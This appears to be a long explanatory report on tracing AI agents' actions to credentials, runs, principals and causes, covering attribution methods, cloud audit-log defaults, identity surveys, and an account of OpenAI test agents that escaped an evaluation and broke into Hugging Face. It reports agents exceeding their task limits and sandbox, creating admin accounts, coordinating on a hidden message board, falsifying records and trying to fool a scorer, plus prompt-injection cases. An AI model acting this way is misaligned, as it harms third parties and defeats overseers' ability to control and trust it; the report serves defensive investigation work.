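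The TracLLM paper offers a proof that covers attackers who expect to be traced. It assumes that the output appears either whenever any one of the hostile passages is present or only when all of them are. Under that assumption, TracLLM with exact Shapley values is certain to include every hostile passage in its list of suspects, provided the list is long enough to hold them all. Real models are less tidy, but the proof supports the intuition that text with a strong effect on the output is hard to hide from a method that measures effects. Wang and colleagues tested AttnTrace directly by optimising hostile text to cause the wrong answer while drawing little attention, and AttnTrace still identified it in every successful attack. When they divided an instruction among several passages, recall was between 0.77 and 0.87. These results are encouraging, but the same people designed both the attacks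 and the method.

### Tracing an action through an agent's log

An agent's harmful action may come many steps after the text that caused it, with legitimate work in between. *AttriGuard* (2026) describes what a tracing method should look for in that case. Normally, the user's instruction is the main cause of each tool call and the documents an agent reads only supply facts, but in an injection, something in the documents determines what the agent does next. Before a tool call goes ahead, AttriGuard checks whether the user's task would still justify it if the documents could supply facts but not give directions.

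Yao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTracer*, use a similar distinction after the event. Their method starts with a harmful action that somebody has already noticed:

1. AgentTracer takes the part of the log between the harmful action and the user request that preceded it.
2. A language model reads the agent's written reasoning and links each tool call to whatever prompted it, such as the request, an email or a web page.
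3. AgentTracer works out what the request allows. A request to send a report to an auditor allows the agent to find and read the report, but not to send it to anyone else.
4. It marks every tool call with an action, target or condition outside those limits.
5. It follows the marked calls backwards. If they lead to outside content, it reports an injection and names the source. If they don't, it reports none, and the agent may simply have made a mistake.

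In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to copy a software release into a code repository. Hostile text on the release page leads the agent to register an attacker's access key and later to clear its own working memory. An auditor who notices only the cleared memory can trace it back to the key and revoke the key.

Yao and colleagues tested AgentTracer on 600 logs of successful attacks, mixed with logs of 9,000 harmless tool calls. It found the exact line where the hostile text entered the log in 94.17% of cases. In a separate comparison on 100 attacks, it scored 94%, and the best of five earlier tracing methods scored 76%. Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, scored 70% when it simply read the logs. Having a language model search the whole history would take 31% more time and 51% more tokens than AgentTracer, though the paper gives no absolute figures for either.

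These are the best results so far for the fourth attribution question, which input caused the action, but they depend on good records. AgentTracer needs the agent's reasoning as well as its tool calls. When the researchers linked calls by time order and ignored the reasoning, accuracy fell from 91% to 74%. Dziemian and colleagues note that the suppliers of leading models typically don't show users the raw reasoning, and written reasoning doesn't always reflect what caused the model's output. The method also relies on a log that the attacker can't alter. Yao and colleagues report no test against an attacker who expects the method to be used, so their result is weaker on this point than AttnTrace's.

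The researchers also left the last step partly untested, because every harmful action in the main test came from an attack. On 100 logs with no injection, they checked only whether AgentTracer wrongly marked legitimate tool calls, which it did for 13 of 369. They didn't run the backward search on those logs, so it's unknown how often AgentTracer would wrongly trace the agent's own mistake to a harmless document.

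A vague request like "triage these tickets" would probably cause trouble too, because AgentTracer judges each call against the user's request. In the experiments, spelling out the limits of a request helped a great deal. When a language model judged each call against the plain wording instead, accuracy dropped to 64%.

### Default identities that reach beyond the task

A customer may never have chosen what its AI agent's account can access. On Google Cloud, a service agent is an account that Google creates and manages so that one of its services can use a customer's resources. Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running AI systems, attached a service agent by default to the AI agents that customers deployed.

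*Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026), a report for the security company XM Cyber, showed that a user with permission to update an agent could take over this default identity. The identity could read every chat session in the project, the agents' stored memories and potentially sensitive files in cloud storage. In a related Vertex AI product for large computing jobs, a user with only a viewer's role could gain an identity that could read and change stored data. The researchers say Google replied that the services were "working as intended" but passed the report to its product team.

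*Double Agents*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a separate test of the same agent service. The researchers deployed a malicious agent and obtained its default credentials. They could use these to read all the data in the customer project's storage, whatever the agent's task, and to download restricted software images that belonged to Google. The credentials' settings nominally covered Gmail, Calendar and Drive, but the default identity lacked the further permissions needed to open them. Google told Unit 42 that other controls prevented the service agent from altering the software images used in production.

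Google did more in response this time. It revised its documentation to explain which accounts and resources Vertex AI uses, and recommended that customers replace the default identity with their own account, limited to the permissions the agent needs. It also changed the deployment process, so the researchers' original code may no longer work. The recommendation is sound, but customers have to make the change themselves, and neither test shows how many have.

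Both teams started with an attacker who could already deploy or change an agent, or at least view the project, and neither used prompt injection. That attacker has much more access than a stranger who writes a support ticket. A hijacked agent could misuse the same permissions only as far as its tools allowed, but someone who stole the agent's identity wouldn't be limited to those tools. The tests are therefore better evidence about stolen identities than about hijacked agents.

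The default identity is also a poor starting point for tracing. Unit 42 describes it as one account per project and per product, so all of a customer's agents that use the default in one project would share it. AgentTracer and similar methods need the log of the right agent, and a shared account's name does not identify which agent that is.

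## What cloud platforms record, and how many organisations can trace their agents

Tracing methods such as AgentTracer need a log to work on. AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure all automatically log changes to a customer's settings. With few exceptions, though, customers have to switch on the logging that shows who read a file.

### What the three clouds log by default

AWS's audit log, CloudTrail, records management events by default but not data events (AWS, *CloudTrail concepts*). Management events concern the setup of an account, such as a new user or a changed permission. Data events are operations on or in a resource, such as reading a file. Customers can log data events for an extra charge (AWS, *Logging data events with CloudTrail*).

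S3, the AWS storage service, keeps files in containers called buckets. According to AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events*, customers can by default see the last 90 days of calls that affect a whole bucket, such as creating it, deleting it or changing its access policy, but not calls that read, write or delete a single file. If the operations agent deleted every file in a bucket and then the bucket itself, CloudTrail would by default record only the bucket's deletion.

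Google Cloud makes a similar distinction. Its Admin Activity logs, which customers can't turn off, record changes to settings. Its Data Access logs record when settings are read and when customers' own data is read, created or changed. These logs are off by default, except for BigQuery, Google's service for analysing large datasets, because they can be very large, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*. Google also logs calls blocked by a security policy, but a hijacked agent that stays within its normal permissions wouldn't trigger those entries.

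Azure's activity log automatically records operations that create, update or delete a resource. Separate resource logs cover what happens inside a resource, but Azure doesn't collect them by default. According to Microsoft's *Diagnostic settings in Azure Monitor*, the customer must create a setting for each resource, so it is easy to miss one. Even a careful administrator may not realise that switching on the "audit" category for an Azure SQL database doesn't start the database's own auditing, which has a separate switch.

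| Cloud | On by default | Off by default |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Changes to the account and its buckets | Reading, writing or deleting individual files |
| Google Cloud | Changes to settings; calls that a security policy blocked | Reading or changing customers' data, except in BigQuery |
| Azure | Creating, updating or deleting resources; changes to access rights | Operations inside a resource, such as reading stored data |

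The defaults make commercial sense, because a busy website may read files from storage millions of times a day and few customers want to pay for a record of each read. But stealing a contract also involves reading a file, so the defaults leave out the entry that an investigator would need most. AWS customers can fix this without logging everything, because they can choose which operations and resources to log. The company with the operations agent could log activity only in the bucket that holds its customers' files.

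### Whose name appears in the entry

When a program acts under an AWS role, the log entry names the role. According to AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element*, the entry can also include the temporary key's identifier, the time AWS issued the key, and a session name. The program that takes on the role supplies the session name, so the name may identify a particular task or be the same every time.

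One role can also take on another, which AWS calls role chaining. Suppose a scheduling server has the role "scheduler" and uses it to take on the role "ops-agent". When the agent reads a file, the log entry shows only "ops-agent". To find the earlier role, an investigator has to look up the call in which AWS issued the temporary key, see who made it, and repeat this for every earlier link. Red Canary, a security company, describes investigators following access keys from role to role this way. An optional field called source identity makes the search unnecessary by keeping one name through the whole chain, but according to AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles*, an administrator has to set it up.

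In this example, the search would end at the scheduling server. The engineer who wrote "triage these tickets" gave that instruction to the agent's runtime and never contacted AWS, so AWS never received the engineer's name.

Google Cloud's *Example logs for service accounts* includes sample entries for several ways of using a service account, Google's term for a service identity. If an employee acts as the account through a short-lived credential, the entry generally identifies both the account and the employee. If a program uses one of the account's long-lived keys, the entry identifies the account and the key but not a person. Google logs the key's creation separately, including who created it, but that employee may have done so years ago and copied the key into a dozen programs.

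The accounts that Google manages for its own services are even harder to trace. Google acknowledges in its documentation that investigators may struggle to tell whose request such an account was carrying out. Log entries for some of these accounts now include the original requester and a job number. Google also replaces the network addresses of some internal calls with a placeholder, which removes one of the better clues to a stolen key.

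Azure doesn't have an exact equivalent of taking on a role. An Azure role is a set of permissions that an administrator assigns to an identity, and the log entry names that identity. According to Microsoft's *Azure Activity Log event schema*, the "caller" field can contain a person's email address or the name of a service identity, and the entry also includes details from the token the caller presented. In Microsoft's sample entry, the caller is an employee called Rob, and the token details include a code for the application he used. If an agent acts with an employee's delegated permission, the log may therefore contain evidence of both, but an investigator who reads only the caller field would blame the employee. If the agent acts under its own identity, the caller field won't name an employee.

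All of this assumes that an agent has one identity, but many have several. *The ultimate guide to AI Agent identities across AWS, Azure & GCP*, from the identity security vendor Silverfort, describes a user who asks an agent built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio for a sales summary. The agent queries the customer database through a connection that belongs to whoever built the agent, posts the summary to a chat under its own identity, and sends an email with the user's permissions. That one conversation produces log entries under three names, in up to three places. Agents on Bedrock, AWS's platform for building them, can have a similar problem. If the agent's tool is a small program with its own role, the storage log records the tool's role, not the agent's.

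### The entry for contract 0381

Suppose the company with the operations agent uses AWS and has switched on logging for its customer files. All runs share the role "ops-agent", and a developer has given them all the same session name. When the agent follows the hostile ticket and copies contract 0381 out of storage, CloudTrail adds an entry like this one, shortened here to the useful fields:

```
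{
  "eventTime": "2026-11-12T02:14:09Z",
  "eventSource": "s3.amazonaws.com",
  "eventName": "GetObject",
  "sourceIPAddress": "10.0.4.17",
  "userIdentity": {
    "type": "AssumedRole",
    "arn": "arn:aws:sts::123456789012:assumed-role/ops-agent/ops-session",
    "accessKeyId": "ASIAEXAMPLE7QXA",
    "sessionContext": {
      "sessionIssuer": { "type": "Role", "userName": "ops-agent" },
      "attributes": { "creationDate": "2026-11-12T01:58:31Z" }
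    }
  },
  "requestParameters": {
    "bucketName": "customer-files",
    "key": "contract-0381"
  }
}
```

"GetObject" is AWS's name for reading a file. In the last part, "key" means the file's name, not a credential. The long line beginning "arn" contains the account number, role and session name.

| Attribution question | Evidence in the entry | Answered? |
|---|---|---|
| Which credential acted? | Temporary key ending 7QXA, for the role "ops-agent" | Yes |
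| Which agent run used it? | Session name "ops-session", the same for every run | No |
| Which principal authorised the action? | None; the company hasn't set up source identity | No |
| Which input caused it? | None; the entry has no field for it | No |

The creation date also helps the investigator a little. AWS issued the key at 01:58:31, so CloudTrail should have an entry from that moment recording the identity that requested it. That would probably be the scheduling server, which started all of the night's runs. The entry would narrow the search to one run if each run had requested its own key, but not if the server had requested one key and shared it among twenty runs.

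AWS wouldn't record this entry under its default settings. If a thief had used a stolen key, the company's own records of the agent's work would be empty too, and the company might never find out that anyone had copied the contract.

### Why the prompts are in a different log

The missing answers are mostly in the agent's own records, which the cloud provider's audit log doesn't include. One company may supply the model, the customer may run the surrounding program on its own servers, and a third party may provide the storage. Each can log only what reaches it. The prompts, the model's outputs and the requests for tools pass through the customer's program but don't reach the storage service. The records would still be separate if one company supplied all three parts, unless it had designed them to share records.

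*The Rogue in the Architecture*, an opinion article by Chauhan, the founder of the security group Cloud Village, describes an invented scenario in which an analyst on a night shift gets an alert that an agent is reading storage and sending data outside the company. The analyst recognises the service identity and the tools, and closes the case. Chauhan argues that analysts can't tell ordinary work from manipulation because cloud logs contain the agent's calls but not the reasoning behind them. The scenario fits the entry for contract 0381.

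Keeping the records apart also limits who can read sensitive material. A transcript of the operations agent's work would include support tickets from forty customers and the text of any contract it opened. Copying that transcript into the general audit log would let every administrator with access to the log read it. Google already requires a more restricted permission to view its Data Access logs.

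Google can log an agent's tool calls in the same system as other cloud activity if the agent reaches Google's services through Google's own MCP servers. These records are Data Access logs, so the customer has to switch them on.

To connect the two logs, an investigator needs an identifier that appears in both. This could be the ID of a temporary key, if each run has its own. It could also be a session name that contains the run's number, or the request number that the cloud returns with each response, if the runtime saves it. The investigator can then match an entry to a run with a simple search.

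Without one, the investigator has to compare times and file names. Suppose the runtime's log shows that run 14 requested contract 0381 at 02:14:08, and CloudTrail records a read of that file one second later. If no other run requested the file around then, the match is fairly convincing. It is weaker if several runs opened the same file, or if a search tool opened 200 files in response to one request. CloudTrail's log files also don't list events in order, so the investigator must sort them by time and rely on the two systems' clocks agreeing. Both logs must also still cover the time of the theft, so a company that deletes its runtime log after a week can't use this method for a theft it discovers a month later.

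Once the two logs are joined, the run's record may also provide the engineer's name and instruction, along with the texts that a tracing method needs.

Providers' own records of AI activity can also have gaps. In 2025 an outside researcher found one in the audit records of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office software, and Microsoft fixed it.

### The survey behind the 28% figure

Documentation describes what organisations could record, but surveys are the main evidence on how many can trace their agents in practice. *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, found that 28% of organisations can trace an agent's actions to a human sponsor across all environments and that 44% use static (long-lived) API keys. Articles about agent security often repeat both figures.

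The report came out on 4 February 2026. According to the press release issued the next day (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), the Alliance ran the survey online in September and October 2025 and received 285 responses from IT and security professionals. Strata Identity, which sells software for managing the identities of people and agents, commissioned and paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The Alliance's own analysts interpreted the results.

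Both figures changed slightly as other publications repeated them. Strata's own summary is one example:

| Figure | Cloud Security Alliance | Strata's summary |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | Can reliably trace agent actions "to a human or system" | Can trace them "back to a human sponsor" |
| 44% | "Use or plan to use" static API keys | "Use" static API keys |

The CloudTrail entry for contract 0381 identifies only a system, the role "ops-agent". A company with only that entry could still truthfully say that it can trace the action to a human or system, so the share of organisations that could name a person may be lower than 28%.

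Only 40% of the organisations had agents in production, while 31% were running pilots or tests and 19% planned to deploy them within a year. Because the 44% figure includes static keys that organisations "plan to use", it does not measure how many used them at the time. Some answers about tracing may also have been expectations.

Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reports that 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions in every environment, 46% could in some, 9% couldn't at all, and 16% were unsure. Tracing in every environment is a strict test, since 66% of the organisations ran agents in public clouds and over a third ran them on their own premises. A company might trace its agents well on AWS and fail the test because of one old in-house server. This may also be why 45% reported having end-to-end session tracing, while only 28% could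 trace actions everywhere.

Strata's summary also states that nearly 80% of organisations deploying autonomous AI can't tell in real time what those systems are doing or who is responsible. That figure appears to rest on the finding that only 21% keep a real-time list of their agents. Another 32% had a list that wasn't updated in real time. Lacking an up-to-date list is a weakness, but a company without one may still log what its agents do.

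If the 285 respondents were a random sample and all answered the question, the 28% figure would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. An online survey by an industry body probably isn't a random sample, so the true uncertainty is larger.

### Two more surveys from early 2026

The Alliance ran a similar survey of 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026 for Aembit, another company that sells identity management for agents. The results, reported in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026), suggest that the shared role in the running example is common. Asked how an agent's identity usually appears when it acts, 43% of respondents named a shared or generic service account, 36% a dedicated identity for the agent, and 31% a human user's identity. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and 52% chose an application or workload identity,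 which may or may not belong to a single agent.

This survey's results on tracing look much closer to the Strata survey's when strong and weak answers are separated. In all, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to "the underlying context or initiator", which at first seems to contradict the Strata survey.

| | Strata survey | Aembit survey |
|---|---|---|
| Strong answer | 28%, reliably in all environments | 25%, strongly agree |
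| Weaker answer | 46%, only in some environments | 44%, somewhat agree |
| Total | 74% | 69% |

The survey questions differ, so the similarity could be partly a coincidence. Still, the results are consistent with about a quarter of organisations being confident that they can trace their agents, and somewhat less than half thinking they can do so some of the time. Quoting only the top row makes the situation sound more alarming than quoting only the bottom row.

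Baron's report also words one of its findings inconsistently. In the body, 68% couldn't "very clearly" distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. The executive summary drops "very", so it counts those who could distinguish them fairly clearly as unable to do so.

A third survey by the Alliance, for the identity company Token Security, drew 418 responses in the same month. It is useful mainly for judging how far to trust the others. TechIntelPro's *Cloud Security Alliance Survey 82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents* reports that 68% had high confidence in their visibility into their AI agents, but 82% had discovered unknown agents in the past year. If both figures describe the same respondents, at least half were confident and had also found unknown agents. A company that searches for hidden agents will find more of them and may feel better informed afterwards, so the two findings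 are compatible, but it would be unwise to treat confidence as a measure of actual visibility.

### How far to trust the figures

All three sponsors sell products for the problem that their survey describes, and all three paid for the research and helped to write the questions. Sponsorship is more likely to affect the choice of questions and headline findings than the accuracy of the numbers. Baron published the finding that 69% thought they could trace an agent's actions, which doesn't help Aembit sell its product, but left it out of the executive summary. The summary does include the 68% who couldn't very clearly tell agents from people. Several of Baron's questions also asked whether people agreed with a worrying statement, such as that agents often receive more access than they need. People tend to agree with statements in surveys, so the 74% agreement with that statement may overstate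 the problem.

The larger weakness is that these figures are self-reported. None comes from a test in which a security team had to trace a real log entry to the run, the person and the cause. Respondents may not know even routine facts. In Baron's survey, a third were unsure how often their organisation replaced its agents' credentials. A team that has never investigated an agent may assume its logs are good enough, then find out during an incident that nobody had switched on logging for file reads.

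Surapani and colleagues reach a similarly gloomy view without relying on these surveys. They reviewed published accounts of deployments and judged that few deployments reliably let people trace every important action to a human, keep it within what that human delegated, and challenge it afterwards. The review did not count organisations, and companies with good private systems may not write about them.

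Baron's question comes closest to measuring whether an organisation could find the hostile ticket. But its wording is "the underlying context or initiator", so a company could truthfully agree even if it could name only the engineer who scheduled the run.

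## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 and how it was traced to OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download. Hugging Face could see much of what the agents had done but couldn't tell whose they were. They belonged to OpenAI, which didn't realise this until a week after the intrusion had ended.

OpenAI was testing two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never planned to release. The test, ExploitGym, requires an agent to break into a piece of software through one particular weakness. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the service that supplied them with software packages, reached the internet, and looked for help in cheating on the test. No outsider had hijacked the agents or stolen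 their identities, so the case is poor evidence about prompt injection, but the investigators had to answer the same four attribution questions as they would after an attack.

### Early warnings at OpenAI

In its 26 August technical report, OpenAI dates the first signs to the spring, when agents that should have been working alone began leaving notes for one another in the package service. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.

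On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that the agents were using the package service as a message board and a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, and it continued.

Tracing led the responders to the right evaluation on that occasion, but they misjudged how serious it was. Better logs would not have fixed that mistake.

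The agents' traffic overloaded the package service, which went down late on 4 July. The next day, responders found that agents had created an administrator account for themselves. The responders took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or see why it mattered. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July with a rebuilt package service, and agents had internet access again the next day.

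### What Hugging Face knew on 16 July

The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole intrusion and that the company didn't know which model the system used. It suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It didn't mention that a developer might have been testing its own models.

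Hugging Face credited its detection to a system that uses a language model to sort and combine security signals. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the company later said that several security tools had produced signals during the attack, but it hadn't raised their priority enough for anyone to put them together at the time.

Hugging Face faced the problem that *Who Owns This Agent?* describes, because another company, OpenAI, had the agents' session logs. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, after reading the disclosure, to ask as a customer whether the intrusion had affected its own data. Neither company yet knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this inquiry to 16 July, based on a conference talk by OpenAI, but the technical report gives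 17 July.

### The match on 20 July

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related calls by the package service's roles. Responders linked the calls to ExploitGym and began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later. They had no reason yet to connect the alert with Hugging Face. The agents behind it were attacking OpenAI's own network six days after the Hugging Face intrusion had ended, and OpenAI treats that activity as separate from the events that led to the intrusion.

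OpenAI therefore discovered the intrusion while investigating something else. It says that its monitoring of the models' written reasoning, introduced since then, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be true, but OpenAI made that assessment after it knew what to look for.

During the clean-up, responders found that agents had been storing files in someone's account on an outside service that OpenAI calls Organization 1. The files included Hugging Face credentials. On 20 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face so that Hugging Face could replace them, and learned that it had already replaced two in response to the intrusion. Hugging Face had also found the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's package service and the same Organization 1 account.

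| Clue | What it showed | Why it was weak alone |
|---|---|---|
| Two stolen credentials | OpenAI's agents had credentials that the intruder had also taken | Two thieves can steal the same credential |
| OpenAI's hostname | The intruder had some connection with OpenAI's package service | An outsider might have been using that service |
| Organization 1 account | Both investigations had found the same storage place | Its password had leaked, so strangers could use it |

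Each clue has another possible explanation, but all three are very unlikely to have turned up in both investigations by chance. OpenAI concluded that day that the two incidents were probably connected, and announced this conclusion on 21 July.

OpenAI's report doesn't make clear when Hugging Face first noticed the hostname. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a review the research organisation carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, describes a more direct clue. On 10 July, agents tried to open accounts and request datasets, and Hugging Face rejected some of them as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server. Automated traffic from a large customer was probably not suspicious enough to investigate.

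OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity "internally". That was true of the alert on 19 July, but OpenAI relied on what Hugging Face told it the next day to link the activity to Hugging Face.

### Rebuilding 17,600 actions

Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on 27 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) dates it to 29 July. That can't be right, because *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) discussed the timeline on 28 July.

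Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. According to the company's explanation, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the agents had taken over a code-testing program on a machine outside OpenAI and Hugging Face and used it as their base. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that machine. It matched the log entries to commands and evaluation submissions, then compared them with its own records from its API and the machines that process datasets.

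The daily totals in noze's summary show how unevenly the work was spread:

| Date in July | Recovered actions |
|---|---|
| 9 | 3,779 |
| 10 | 1,135 |
| 11 | 7,677 |
| 12 | 3,892 |
| 13 | 1,130 |

More than a quarter of the actions took place on the first two days, before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face later corrected its wording on this point. The recovered campaign lasted about four and a half days, but the activity inside Hugging Face lasted only about two and a half.

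Fortune (2026) reported that most of the actions in the total failed. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the timeline, said that the agents made every destructive cloud call in a mode that simulates the action without carrying it out. An investigator who searched only for the names of destructive commands would have greatly overestimated the damage.

Hugging Face had thousands of log entries, too many to read by hand, so it used language models to analyze them. It first tried commercial models, including Anthropic's Claude models. The analysis required submitting real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

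Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, so the analysis did not send the stolen credentials outside the company. The model helped to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials that the agents had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. It also deciphered most of the agents' encrypted data. According to noze, an ordinary search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that Hugging Face eventually recovered. The rest were in the logs too, but encrypted.

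Hugging Face says the analysis took hours when it would usually have taken days, but its disclosure gives no error rate. METR's experience is a reason for some caution. METR's reviewers used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the agents' records, after OpenAI removed the safety filters that had obstructed them too. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

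### What obscured the trail

OpenAI had deliberately given many research workloads the same credential for the package service, so the credential in a log entry couldn't identify the run. After the July outage, OpenAI stopped giving the credential to new workloads. But according to Willison's account of the conference talk, the agents then exchanged messages through a part of the service that didn't require a login, so there was no longer a credential to look up.

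The agents' own records filled much of this gap. Agents on the message board made up their own names, such as PHASEONE10841, which was taken from a task, so a name alone doesn't prove who posted a message. METR's reviewers chose 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts of individual runs for the action that posted each one. From this they estimated that the runs in their collection of about 1,300 transcripts produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

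Most of the transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because temporary machines had reset during the run. About 7% also contained some records that agents had falsified, apparently in small tests aimed at an automated scorer rather than at human investigators.

Many of the account names in Hugging Face's logs belonged to uninvolved people, so an investigator who started with a name would have ended up questioning someone whose password had leaked. OpenAI says that on 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the message board. METR mentions only two. The password for the Organization 1 account came from a public archive of leaked text. In all, OpenAI counted four accounts that its agents had accessed during the incident, on four outside services.

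The agents later obtained Hugging Face's service credentials and a key for signing new ones. After that, a valid credential in the log no longer proved that Hugging Face had issued it.

Network addresses were also of little help. Hugging Face said the agents worked from "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes", meaning temporary machines that may be gone by the time anyone asks who rented them. The agents also sent commands and stolen data through ordinary public websites, such as services for sharing text or taking screenshots of web pages. According to noze, the timeline lists more than a hundred single-use addresses on one service alone. The victim sees traffic to or from a well-known website and needs that website's records to trace it further.

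### One intruder or 700

The public services that hid the agents' location also preserved evidence that outsiders could find. The security company HiddenLayer found two public Hugging Face repositories where the agents had left their tools and stolen data. HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) describes the 510 files the company retrieved, which cover less than nine hours on 11 and 12 July.

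The files puzzled the researchers because the intruder had written the same login tool at least three times and had run one attack on six copies of the same program within six minutes. HiddenLayer described an actor with "immense capability but with limited memory and no coherent strategy". It listed several possible explanations, including many copies of a model working at once.

METR's transcripts show that the intruder had seemed forgetful at least partly because it was hundreds of separate runs. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and around 700 of them joined the attack. From outside, they had looked like one intruder, and Hugging Face's timeline refers to "the agent" in the singular. HiddenLayer warned that the quality of the tools revealed very little about who had made them, and said it couldn't independently prove where the files came from.

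The inside and outside evidence do agree on one point of timing. HiddenLayer's last file dates from 01:38 UTC on 12 July, and METR found that a large share of the agents had stopped running around 01:30. METR's times are approximate and it doesn't know why the agents stopped, but the match is some evidence that both sets of records are reliable.

### What caused the intrusion

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI and Hugging Face initially described the intrusion as an attempt to steal the test's solutions, but within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer for any task. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check whether they had obtained the answer by the permitted route. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include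 this check, so they could have submitted the answers and passed.

In its technical report, published the same day as METR's review, OpenAI still says the agents were looking for solutions online. Hugging Face had first described the five customer datasets the agents accessed as containing solutions, but by then it said only that the datasets' names and files suggested a connection.

METR had the best evidence of motive because it could read the agents' reasoning. Hugging Face could see from its logs which files the agents opened, but an agent looking for answers might well open the same files as one studying the scorer. HiddenLayer found tools that went far beyond either purpose, and couldn't distinguish them from those of an intruder with much wider aims. Written reasoning is still imperfect evidence, and METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to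 read the transcripts. The reviewers say they can't rule out that the model misled them.

The causes of the agents' behaviour are better documented than in most incidents. Of the benchmark's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some of the 198 may have been impossible. METR cites an estimate by the benchmark's creators that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the intended weakness, which is more than the 22% that went unsolved at OpenAI.

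Messages from other agents also influenced which agents joined the attack. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90% took part. METR also examined 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work that originated with a single coordinating agent. The agents had extended the chain of delegation themselves, and no person approved the later steps.

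| Attribution question | Hugging Face's disclosure, 16 July | Published evidence by 26 August |
|---|---|---|
| Which credential acted? | Several stolen service credentials | Many of the credentials, and where the agents found them |
| Which agent run used it? | Unknown model and operator | Two OpenAI models; individual runs for most message-board activity |
| Which principal authorised the action? | Unknown | OpenAI authorised the test, but not the intrusion |
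| Which input caused it? | Unknown | Probably impossible tasks and other agents' messages |

Every run began with a task from OpenAI. But METR says the instructions clearly limited each agent to the intended weakness in its target, and attacking Hugging Face went far beyond that. Forlini notes that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt, so outsiders can't judge whether its wording contributed to the attack.

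### Advantages that other investigators may not have

This case shows that an agent can be traced even if it uses stolen credentials and hides behind relays. It also shows that tracing can take a week when the operator has kept detailed records and wants to help, and that the operator may not know it has something to look for. A criminal gang wouldn't have written to Hugging Face to have its stolen credentials cancelled. Without that message, Hugging Face would have had two good leads, the hostname and the Organization 1 account, but would have needed OpenAI's help to get much further.

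The investigators also had unusual resources. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike among other advisers, and Hugging Face brought in outside specialists. METR and Redwood sent three people to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The company with the operations agent could hardly spend that much to find out who had taken contract 0381.

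Even so, no outsider has checked the whole account. OpenAI set the dates that METR could examine and could remove non-public information from METR's review. METR says that, apart from the removals the review points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to the review's conclusions. But the reviewers didn't examine the attack on OpenAI's own network or check the claims in OpenAI's report, and they couldn't run the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved.

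Dubach points out that one unusual test with reduced safeguards can't show how often agents will do this. It also can't show how often investigators will trace an intrusion, because an untraced one is unlikely to lead to three detailed reports. If nobody had traced this one, the public would know about it only from Hugging Face's first disclosure, which listed the model as unknown.

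## Other incidents involving agents and agent credentials

The Hugging Face intrusion and some other recorded incidents had no outside attacker. In the rest, an outside attacker used an agent's stolen credentials, hijacked an agent, or ran their own agents. The important details in each case are whose identity appeared in the logs, how long the real actor stayed unknown, and what evidence identified that actor.

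### A stolen identity: the Salesloft Drift breach

Drift is an AI chat agent owned by Salesloft, a sales software company. Companies connect Drift to their other systems to keep track of conversations with customers. These systems often include Salesforce, where many companies store customer records. To make the connection, a company gives Drift an OAuth token, a credential that lets one application use another without a password.

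In August 2025, thieves used these tokens to copy large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected, according to The Hacker News (2025). Google's threat intelligence group and its security company, Mandiant, published the original report, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025).

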